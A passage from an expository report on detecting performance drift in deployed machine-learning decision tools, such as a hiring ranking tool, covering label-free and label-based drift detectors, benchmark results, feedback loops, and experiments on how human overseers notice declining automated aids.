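A change can go undetected even when it makes a tool much less accurate. Suppose that half of all applicants write a tailored letter, and that a tool recommends exactly those applicants. At first, 80% of people with tailored letters would do the job well, compared with 40% of the others, so the tool is right about 70% of applicants. Later, tailoring no longer predicts performance, and 60% of both groups would do well. The tool is now right about only half of the applicants. But half the letters are still tailored, the tool still recommends half of the applicants, and 60% of all applicants would still do well.

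Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), practitioners at American Express, accept this limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. They say that without labels one can detect a change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, but not a change in P(Y|X) alone.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans made in 2008, then used the monitors to compare the inputs, the scores and two measures of the model's confidence in each later year with those in 2008. In one test, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome of 3% of loans in the first year, rising to 25% in the later years. None of the four measurements changed. The monitors never use the outcomes, so this result was inevitable, and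 the test checks the software more than the theory.

In the untouched data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that the combined alert reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until the data ended in 2018. It therefore could not signal any new change during those years. The alert showed that the loans no longer resembled those of 2008, but not whether the model's predictions had become worse. When Solozobov added noise to the inputs and also reversed outcomes, the monitors gave the same readings as with the noise alone, so an operator could not have used them to tell a change in the borrowers from a change in what made them default.

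The limit applies only if the model is fixed and the inputs keep the same distribution. If an update or retraining has changed the tool, the provider can run a stored set of applications through the old and new versions and compare the scores. If each version always gives the same application the same score, this comparison reveals a shift of half a point immediately, with no sampling error and no need for labels. If the inputs also change, as the letters on Freelancer.com did, a monitor of inputs can detect the change.

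People can also know things that are not in the input data X. A recruiter who interviews the highest-scoring applicants may notice that recent ones are less impressive than earlier ones, which provides a weak but early label. This is a reason to keep people involved in monitoring, though one recruiter probably sees too few applicants to detect anything but a large change.

### What newer methods assume instead

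Several recent methods are designed to detect harmful change with fewer labels or none. Those that use no labels rely on an assumption instead.

The simplest method estimates a tool's current accuracy from its own confidence. If the tool attaches a probability to each prediction, and those probabilities have been accurate in the past, their average estimates how often its predictions are correct. The estimate fails if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, because the tool remains as confident as before. Solozobov notes in a paper on delayed labels that such estimates then typically overstate performance.

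*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict which cases the first one gets wrong. In one experiment, the first model classified photographs of celebrities and did badly on men with blond hair. A second model can learn to recognise such cases without having the right answer for any of them. In use, the monitor tracks the share of cases that the second model flags and raises an alarm when that share is clearly higher than it was on the original data.

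The method has a mathematical guarantee against false alarms. The second model wrongly flags some cases that the first model handles well, and the guarantee requires that these make up no larger a share of all cases in use than they did originally. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests.

The guarantee does not cover missed changes. The second model learned from old labels, so if the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the mix of inputs does not, the share of flagged cases stays the same. Even without this problem, the method misses many changes. Using US census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained an income model for each state in 2014 and applied it to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the shifts that increased the model's errors, and about 2% of its alarms were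 false. On shifts the researchers created, it detected 83%, and 11% of its alarms were false.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that relies on disagreement between models. The reasoning is that models which agree on familiar cases will diverge where the training data gave them little guidance. D3M's final layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The monitor draws many of these, counts how often each disagrees with the average prediction, and records the highest rate. It does this repeatedly on familiar data to establish a normal range, then raises an alarm if the rate for a batch of new cases is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

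With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected a harmful shift 69% of the time in heart disease records, 74% in everyday photographs and 99% in images of tissue. With batches of 10, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The results for heart disease varied widely between runs. Unlike Detectron, its closest alternative, D3M does not need the training data once the model is in use, which is an advantage when the data are private, as job applications are.

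The proof that disagreement tracks real deterioration assumes that the correct answer for any given input is the same before and after the change, i.e. that there has been no concept drift. D3M can warn a company that its tool is now scoring unfamiliar kinds of applicants and is likely to make errors as a result, but not that the correct scores for familiar kinds of applications have changed.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does use labels, and aims to get more evidence from each one. For every new case, the method measures how wrong the prediction was and ranks that error among earlier ones, giving a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the error is unusually large. If nothing has changed, every value is equally likely. The method then works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the numbers will not be evenly spread. A bet on low numbers might multiply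 the money by 1.4 when the number is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9. Such bets win nothing on average while the system is stable, so a large fortune is evidence of change. If the alarm sounds at 100 times the starting amount, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

WATCH extends this older idea by giving past cases different weights to allow for mild changes in the inputs, so a harmless change in the population need not cause an alarm. It also runs a second gambler that uses only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds and the second gambler has won little, the likely cause is concept drift. This distinction would help a provider, because retraining on a broader mix of applicants won't fix the problem if the old labels are out of date.

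On three datasets with an abrupt concept drift, WATCH raised the alarm after 116 to 190 labelled cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for an older method with the same limit on false alarms. The company with five labels a month would therefore wait about two to three years for WATCH's alarm.

The guarantee also requires that the method estimate the change in the inputs correctly, and that any drift not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition in a later version, after finding that their original theorem was wrong without it. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

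### How detectors perform in benchmarks

Worked examples and guarantees describe performance under favourable conditions. On messier benchmark data, the standard detectors achieve modest results even when every label arrives immediately.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They first shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one of four changes at a random point. They made one class of cases rarer, gave one class the label of another, rearranged the input features, or removed all cases with high values of one feature. They tested an abrupt and a gradual form of each change. In the gradual form, the share of altered cases rose steadily over 500 to 2,500 cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers repeated every test 50 times and tuned each detector on the six datasets not used in that test.

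Of the four changes, swapping labels is the clearest case of concept drift, because the inputs stay the same. The table gives average results for eight detectors on label swaps. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of drifts the detector caught. The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Detector | F1, abrupt | Precision, gradual | Recall, gradual |
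|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ABCD | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD did best, catching more than half of the gradual drifts, but more than three quarters of their alarms were false. GMA caught every drift by raising alarms almost constantly. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, scored zero, as the proof above implies. But it scored 0.98, the best result in the benchmark, when the researchers rearranged the features abruptly.

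CUSUM did much worse in the benchmark than in the worked example. The example assumed that the normal error rate was known exactly and that errors doubled overnight. In the benchmark, the swap affected only one class of cases, out of as many as ten. The underlying model also kept learning from the new labels, so its errors could rise and fall again before a slow detector reacted, whereas a frozen model would leave the detector more time.

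Cerqueira and colleagues found gradual drift harder to detect than abrupt drift. They left out incremental drift, the kind in the running example, but it is unlikely to be easier to detect, for the reasons given earlier.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) is a second benchmark, which tested ten detectors on 16 datasets using the detectors' default settings. Its score multiplies the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that were correct, and a measure of speed. The paper does not group the datasets by type of drift, but when it orders them by score, those with gradual drift are mostly at the difficult end. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

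They ran three detectors on the same artificial stream with gradual drift, but varied the model whose errors the detectors monitored. Across the combinations of detector and model, the detectors missed between 20% and 80% of the drifts, and the average delay ranged from about 360 to 2,860 cases. DDM raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 cases with one model and about once every 1,400 with another. Published results for a detector on one system are therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, and a provider would have to test the detector on its own tool, preferably by introducing artificial drifts as the benchmarks do.

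### When a system influences its own labels

Every method that uses labels assumes that they are independent evidence about the system, but retraining can undermine that assumption. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam et al., 2020) describes the problem. Clinicians act on a model's predictions, their actions shape the medical records, and the next version of the model learns from those records.

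Such a loop can also hide drift. In the earlier example, the ranking tool retrains every month on the recruiter's invitations. Suppose the provider also uses those invitations as labels for monitoring. The recruiter follows the threshold of 70 in 95% of cases, so the measured error rate in the first month is 5%. A year later, women's scores have fallen by six points, but the recruiter still follows the threshold in 95% of cases, so the measured error rate is still 5%. The provider has plenty of labels, but they mostly repeat the tool's output. A CUSUM set to p0 = 5% would therefore behave exactly as it did at the start, even though women now receive over a third fewer invitations.

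Real outcomes are better evidence, but the tool influences those too, because it affects who gets hired. If it starts scoring women more harshly, the women who still pass the threshold are on average stronger candidates than before. They may well do better in the job, which would lower the error rate among new employees. Monitoring would then show an improvement while the tool was turning away more good applicants, because no job outcome is ever recorded for the people it rejects.

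Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. If a hospital model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the record shows a warning followed by no deterioration. A naive count treats this as a false alarm, and a model that retrains on it will learn to give fewer warnings for similar patients. Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss it in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2024), where they use causal reasoning to choose what to monitor.

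Frequent retraining makes the error rate harder to interpret even without such a loop. The error rate stays flat when retraining on sound labels corrects the model as the world changes, but it can also stay flat while harm grows if the labels come from the system's own decisions. A provider that resets its detector after each retraining, and treats the new version's error rate as normal, also loses the comparison with the original assessment.

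To collect labels that the tool could not have influenced, the recruiter could assess a random sample of applications each month before seeing their scores. At 20 applications a month, collecting the 150 cases needed to tell a 10% error rate from a 5% one would take seven and a half months, and collecting 820 would take nearly three and a half years. These labels would still be the recruiter's judgements, not records of how people did in the job. To get such records, the company would have to hire a few people whom the tool had ranked low, which is expensive, and few managers would accept it.

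## Experiments on people whose automated aid slowly gets worse

A recruiter keeps no running total of a tool's errors and has only a general sense of how it has behaved. Psychologists have measured how useful this general sense is by giving people an automated aid, changing its reliability (the share of its recommendations that are correct), and recording how they respond. In most of these experiments, reliability changes abruptly. Three studies from Dalhousie University in Canada and one from Paderborn University in Germany come closest to gradual drift because they lower reliability in steps.

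### Trust in a declining aid

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked 98 people, most of them from a psychology department's participant pool, to play a geologist who classifies soil samples. Each sample was a picture of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and participants had to say which colour dominated. The aid gave its recommendation before the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. For 45 participants, the aid's accuracy started at 100% and fell by 10 percentage points every 50 trials until it reached 50%, which is chance level. For the other 53, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Participants were never told whether an answer was correct. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they could trust the system.

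Trust in the declining aid held up at first and then fell, but trust in the improving aid also fell, and more steadily. The two groups' ratings followed significantly different courses, so reliability had some influence. Still, a falling trust rating alone would not have shown whether the aid was getting worse or better.

In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable, and their trust rose over four blocks as the aid improved to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after a very poor start. However, people trusted the 70% aid less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted the 50% one, which doesn't fit this conclusion well.

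*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated the first design, except that participants answered before they saw the recommendation and could then revise their answer. The researchers recruited 139 online workers but analysed only the 80 whose initial answers were right at least 56.7% of the time, because the others had probably not been trying. This time trust did not measurably change in either group, and the aid that went from perfect to useless received much the same ratings as the one that went from useless to perfect.

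Without feedback, participants could judge the aid almost only by how often it agreed with them. Someone who would be right about 75% of the pictures unaided would agree with the aid on 75% of pictures when it is perfect, 70% when its reliability is 90%, and 50% when its reliability is 50%. Each ten-point drop in reliability removes two or three agreements from a block of 50, and chance alone typically moves that count by about three. Agreements fall by a large amount over the whole experiment, from about 37 per block to 25, but to notice this a person would have to remember the first block while working through the last.

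Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed another 80 online workers the true answer after every trial, so in the last block the declining group saw the aid fail about 25 times in 50. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and their ratings did not fall significantly as it got worse. Holland and Neyedli suspect that these people judged the aid early and then became less critical, a form of automation complacency (checking a system less than its real error rate warrants). A null result from 80 people cannot rule out a small change in trust, but a small change would be a poor response to an aid that had gone from perfect to useless.

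The Paderborn study, *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), found that people responded slightly when the advice they received got worse. In four experiments, 131 people in total either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had learned or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session, and in the second they received advice on 216 images from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in the next three blocks, and then 90% again. The described procedure includes feedback only in the practice trials.

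Participants rated their trust and distrust from 1 to 7 after every second block and at the end. Their ratings did not change substantially after the first drop in accuracy, to 75%. At the next rating, after the blocks at 60% and 45%, in which nearly half of the advice was wrong, trust was slightly lower and distrust slightly higher, with regression coefficients of 0.17 and 0.14. The paper's abstract reports these two changes the wrong way round. Neither rating returned to its earlier level once the advice improved.

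### Decisions that follow the aid down

People might respond to a change in an aid without reporting less trust in it. In all three Dalhousie studies, among participants whose aid went through the full range of reliability, accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. This mostly shows that people kept following the aid, though it could be mistaken for adaptation.

To see why, let a be the share of initial answers that are right, r the aid's reliability, and s the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. If people give way equally often whether they were right or wrong, revising their answers gains (1 − a) × r × s correct answers and loses a × (1 − r) × s. The result simplifies to:

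final accuracy = a + s × (r − a)

Someone who is right 75% of the time and gives way in half of all disagreements with an aid will be right 87.5% of the time if the aid is perfect and 62.5% of the time if it is useless. If they recognised that the aid was useless, they would ignore it and stay at 75%.

Holland and colleagues measured s directly. It fell by roughly 3 percentage points per block as the aid declined, and rose by about 2 as the aid improved. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant alone. If the person in the example gave way in 35% of disagreements by the last block instead of 50%, final accuracy would be about 66%, which recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost to the useless aid. People seem to have adjusted their behaviour a little without reporting any loss of trust, but not enough to protect their accuracy.

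The Paderborn results support the same conclusion. The researchers measured performance as d′, a statistic that separates the ability to tell two categories apart from a general preference for one answer. It is zero for guessing, and for someone with no such preference a d′ of 2.0 corresponds to about 84% correct. Performance was about 2.0 while the advice was good, dropped to 1.3 or 1.4 (roughly 75% correct) during the 72 cases with bad advice, and returned to 2.0 afterwards. Outside an experiment, a tool could give bad advice for weeks or months, and it would not improve by itself.

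Participants accepted wrong advice less often than right advice, so they were not simply obeying the aid. Their review of individual cases caught some errors, but not enough to make up for the aid's decline.

The Paderborn researchers also tested whether a written warning would help. Half of the participants read beforehand that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The others read only that the AI was very good but made some errors. The warning gave no clear protection against wrong advice, and warned participants gained slightly less from right advice. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit. A similar sentence in a provider's instructions for use would probably not help much, though a reminder that stays on the screen might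 work better than one that people read once.

### Estimating reliability case by case

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships on a maritime display with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, the students saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct answer. They then estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right, a more precise measure than trust.

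In one experiment, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, while a comparison group had a constant 75%. In the other, reliability fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, and returned to 90% after 40 ships. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analyses both experiments together with a third, in which reliability started at 90% or 60% and then moved to 75%. The combined data came from 240 people, who each gave up to 160 estimates.

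Here people's estimates did, on average, move towards the aid's true reliability after each change, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The most recent outcome had a large effect, so a single error could sharply lower an estimate. After a bad period, people underestimated the aid even when it was working well again. Hutchinson and colleagues found that such a period also made people's estimates diverge from how often they accepted the aid's advice. An overseer's stated opinion of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how much the tool influences decisions.

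### Two models of how people learn from errors

Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how such estimates change. The simplest successful one is the delta rule. After each case, a person moves the old estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With an estimate of 90% and α = 0.03, a correct recommendation raises the estimate to 90.3% and an incorrect one lowers it to 87.3%. Old cases count for less and less but never drop out entirely.

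The model that fitted best overall runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow estimate and switches to the fast one when the two are far apart. In the group that started at 90%, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the switch happened at a gap of 31 percentage points. If both estimates start at 90%, one error produces a gap slightly too small to trigger the switch. After two errors in a row, the slow estimate is 85% and the fast one is 38%, so the person switches to the fast estimate and now thinks the aid is right less than half the time.

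These learning rates explain the lag. If reliability drops from 90% to 70%, a slow learner with α = 0.03 will, on average, still estimate it at 76% after 40 cases. In the group that experienced this drop, the average slow rate was only 0.01, which gives an estimate of 83% after the same number of cases.

Gradual drift affects such a learner differently. If reliability falls evenly from 90% to 80% over 1,000 cases and α = 0.03, the slow estimate trails the true value by only about a third of a percentage point on average, although chance moves it up and down by four or five points. The person ends up with roughly the right figure, 80%, but the delta rule keeps no record that it used to be 90%. The fast estimate declines along with the slow one, so the drift itself never opens the gap between them that would signal a change. Only chance runs of errors do that, and they become more common as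 the aid gets worse. This calculation goes beyond what the experiments tested, but it suggests that someone can judge a tool's current reliability accurately and still not notice that it has drifted. A monitor that compares each month only with the previous one has the same weakness.

The second model, from earlier work by Gallistel and colleagues on how people perceive probabilities, follows the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". A person keeps the current estimate until recent outcomes contradict it strongly enough. The person then decides whether a change has occurred and, if so, discards everything from before it and starts a new estimate. Sometimes the person reconsiders and deletes the last supposed change. A drift detector works similarly. Someone who learns this way would at least know that something had changed, although they would take a long time to abandon the old estimate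 during a slow decline.

People differed in how they learned. The best model was clear for 83% of participants. Among these, the two delta rules together were best for 26% to 61%, depending on the experimental condition, the "if it ain't broke" model for 9% to 37%, and a model with no learning for 7% to 47%. The 47% came from the group whose aid dropped from 90% to 70% accuracy. Strickland and colleagues caution that some of the people who fit the no-learning model may not have been trying. Still, nearly half of the clearly classified people in that group gave estimates that showed no sign of the drop, even though it tripled the aid's error rate and feedback followed every case.

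### Asking directly whether something has changed

None of these studies asked participants whether the aid had changed, but Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) did in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort coloured objects into two bins. They could see each mistake and had no other task. Once they felt they understood how reliable the robot was, they pressed a button, after which its reliability either stayed the same or abruptly changed by 25 or 50 percentage points. They watched for as long as they liked and then reported an increase, a decrease or no change.

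Participants were right in 67% of trials with a 50-point change and 48% of trials with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right in only 36% of trials, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, and wrongly reported a change in the rest.

Part of the problem was that participants decided too soon, typically after watching the robot sort five to seven objects. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, about five observations are enough to tell a reliability of 25% from a known 75%, but telling 50% from 75% takes about 21. Participants who watched for longer were right more often.

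False alarms of this kind fit an older theory. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed people sequences of coloured balls from a source that might have changed partway through, and asked how likely it was that it had. People paid attention to the latest signals but too little to how informative each signal was and how often changes occurred. They therefore overreacted most when changes were rare and the signals noisy, and underreacted most when changes were frequent and the signals clear. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found a similar pattern among people forecasting demand.

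When recruiters judge a ranking tool that seldom changes by the varied performance of a few new employees, they are in a stable setting with noisy signals. The theory suggests that they will suspect drift too often in such a setting. Excess suspicion does not protect against drift, because if a recruiter suspects it after every bad hire, colleagues will learn to discount the suspicion even when it is correct.

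### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what changed, what participants could see and what the researchers asked:

| Study | Change in the aid | Correct answers visible? | What people reported | Did reports follow the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 100% to 50% in steps, or the reverse | No | Trust | Partly on the way down, not on the way up from 50% |
| Holland and colleagues | The same | No | Trust | No |
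| Holland and Neyedli | The same | After every trial | Trust | No |
| *Interacting with fallible AI* | 90% to 45% in steps, then back to 90% | In practice trials | Trust and distrust | Slightly, and only after a large decline |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Sudden shifts of 20 to 60 points | After every case | Chance that the next output is right | Yes, with a lag |
| Furuya and colleagues | None, or a sudden shift of 25 or 50 points | Yes | Increase, decrease or no change | In about half to two thirds of changes |

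The results seem to depend a great deal on what the researchers asked. Holland and Neyedli, and Hutchinson and colleagues, all gave feedback after every case and changed the aid by a wide margin, yet trust stayed flat in one study while probability estimates moved in the other. Trust can depend on first impressions, how much a person likes having help, or how hard the task feels. Stating a probability after each case also makes people pay attention to the aid's record. The comparison is imperfect because one study used online workers and gradual steps, while the other used students and sudden shifts. But a company that wants its recruiters to notice drift would probably learn more from having them regularly write down an estimate of the tool's error rate than from asking whether they still trust it.

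Feedback also makes a difference, at least when the contrast in accuracy is extreme. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed science and logic questions with a language model instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. With feedback after each conversation, they learned within a few questions to rely more on an assistant that was always right, whose advice they took 67% of the time, than on one that was always wrong, whose advice they took 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Each assistant's accuracy was constant during the early questions, so those questions tested whether people could recognise a bad adviser, which should be easier than recognising one that is getting worse.

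Even with good evidence, people tend to revise their opinions too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed constant within each one. People's estimates of that accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. Their estimates also carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. A recruiter who has used a tool successfully to hire engineers may therefore be too confident in it when first using it to hire sales staff.

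This result is compatible with Furuya and colleagues' study, in which observers were too quick to report changes. The two studies asked for different things, and the same person can do this and still be too slow to revise an estimate. Neither habit helps with drift that is small compared with the noise.

The evidence is most consistent on how large a change can be without people reliably noticing or reacting to it. A drop from 90% to 75% did not visibly affect trust in the Paderborn study, and many people did not react to a drop from 90% to 70% in the ship task. When the robot's reliability changed by 25 points, fewer than half of the reports were correct. If a tool's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, its reliability changes by only five points, less than in any of these studies.

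### From an hour in a laboratory to a year of applications

Most participants were students or online workers doing simple tasks for course credit or a small payment. Professionals might do better. In the study by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability, which could mean that people who can judge the cases themselves are better judges of the aid. But most participants had only one task, and Strickland and colleagues point out that people who divide their attention between several may stop tracking an aid's performance and fall back on their previous opinion of it.

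The experiments also sped up the decline. The Dalhousie aid lost 50 percentage points over 300 trials, and the Paderborn advice lost 45 within 72 images. Real drift can be far smaller and take a year, during which people forget how the tool first performed. A year also gives them time to compare experiences with colleagues, check records and hear complaints, which these participants could not do. No experiment described here tested whether such help makes up for the slower pace.

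In most of the experiments the aid's errors were random, whereas real drift may be concentrated in certain cases. An expert who knows which cases to check could notice concentrated drift more easily, like a doctor who has learned that a tool does badly on patients with particular symptoms. But anyone who rarely sees those cases could miss it.

The largest difference is that every recommendation in these experiments was either right or wrong, and even participants without feedback could sometimes see that the aid had made a mistake. When the ranking tool gives a woman 66 points instead of 72, nothing on the screen shows that the score is wrong.

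## Experiments on sustained watching, complacency and rare errors

In the experiments on aids whose performance declined, people had to respond to every recommendation, but an overseer at work may scroll past hundreds of outputs that are nearly all fine while other tasks wait. Older research, much of it on radar operators and pilots, shows that people detect fewer errors as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People busy with other tasks are also prone to automation complacency, which means they check a reliable machine too little.

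### The clock test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. As Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

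Later studies have found the same decline many times. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review about 75 years of this research and call the effect ubiquitous. They also report that in Mackworth's own experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Observers have only a moment to notice a double jump of the pointer, whereas a recruiter can look at a score for as long as necessary. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to people watching a live system, such as an operator following an AI agent's actions as they happen.

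### Noticing less or reporting less

Someone who detects fewer errors may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average, but the bell curves showing the amount of evidence from correct and wrong outputs overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a threshold and report every output above it.

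Sensitivity is the d′ from the Paderborn study: the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A reviewer with a high criterion has a response bias towards saying nothing. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reports (hits), F the share of correct outputs reported by mistake (false alarms), and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

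d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Two reviewers who both have a d′ of 1.5 are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but their detection rates can differ. A reviewer with a criterion of 0 catches 77% of wrong outputs and queries 23% of correct ones, while one with a criterion of 0.75 catches 50% and queries 7%. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises much vigilance research for relying on the detection rate alone, which would hide the fact that the two reviewers are equally able.

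Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers' threshold for reporting a signal or their sensitivity to it changes during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold rose while sensitivity stayed the same, and Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. One early proposal was that slow tasks mainly affect the threshold and fast ones also reduce sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate suggest that people may also stop looking for a while. This produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one recent study found all three changes, but that later studies using the same approach confirmed only the shift in threshold and the lapses of attention.

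For oversight this is fairly good news, because lapses and thresholds are easier to change than a person's ability to recognise errors.

### When errors are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that people had become used to answering "no" too quickly, and showed that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then found that in harder searches people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their last answer.

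An experiment from the 1960s suggests what is going on. As Klein and Feltmate describe it, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger, which happened in between 2% and 36% of rows. With more frequent targets, both hits and false alarms increased. (The review at one point gives the direction of the shift in threshold the other way round, but more of both means a lower threshold.)

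Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If a share p of outputs is wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should set the criterion at

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a d′ of 1.5, this ideal reviewer catches 77% of errors when 50% of outputs are wrong, 24% when 10% are wrong, 11% when 5% are wrong, and 1% when 1% are wrong. When almost every output is correct, most suspicious-looking outputs are correct too, so querying them creates more mistakes than it prevents.

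If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer at an error rate of 5% catches 63% of errors and queries 12% of correct outputs. The ideal reviewer would catch only 11% of errors if the two mistakes were equally bad, and a manager who complains about every unnecessary query pushes reviewers back towards that rate, probably without knowing it.

### Complacency, and whether it is a mistake

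Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the first clear experiment on complacency in 1993. People with no pilot training used a flight simulator in which they had to steer, manage fuel and monitor the engine instruments. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) summarises the results. Participants who monitored the engines themselves detected over 70% of the problems. They detected substantially fewer when automation monitored the engines and they had to catch its failures while still steering and managing fuel. The effect disappeared when catching those failures was their only task.

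The experiment also compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability kept changing. People who had several tasks were most complacent when reliability was high and constant, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019). The paper also reviews later work, which found that people catch more failures when a system is less reliable, but still fewer than when they do the job by hand. People who miss failures look at the automated display less often, and moving the display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem.

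A good ranking tool used by a busy recruiter meets both conditions, because it works well for months at a time and reading its scores is a small part of the recruiter's day.

Overseers can become inattentive for reasons other than trust in the machine. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered around obstacles. It chose the wrong side 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. Participants trusted the worse autopilot less, but their minds wandered just as often. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability on mind wandering.

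Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because checking a reliable system only occasionally can be rational. Merritt and colleagues agree, explaining that people are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal, and few workplaces have calculated the optimal rate.

A rough calculation for one recruiter shows how the objection works and where it fails. Suppose that carefully checking a score takes two minutes and catches 40% of errors, and that each missed error wastes an hour of the company's time. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 60 = 1.2 minutes on average, so the recruiter does better to skip it. At 10%, it saves 2.4 minutes, so it is worth doing. The recruiter should start checking when the error rate passes about 8%, but a recruiter who has sensibly stopped checking will not know when that happens. The calculation also considers only a single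 case, so it leaves out the information each check provides about the tool.

### Following a wrong recommendation

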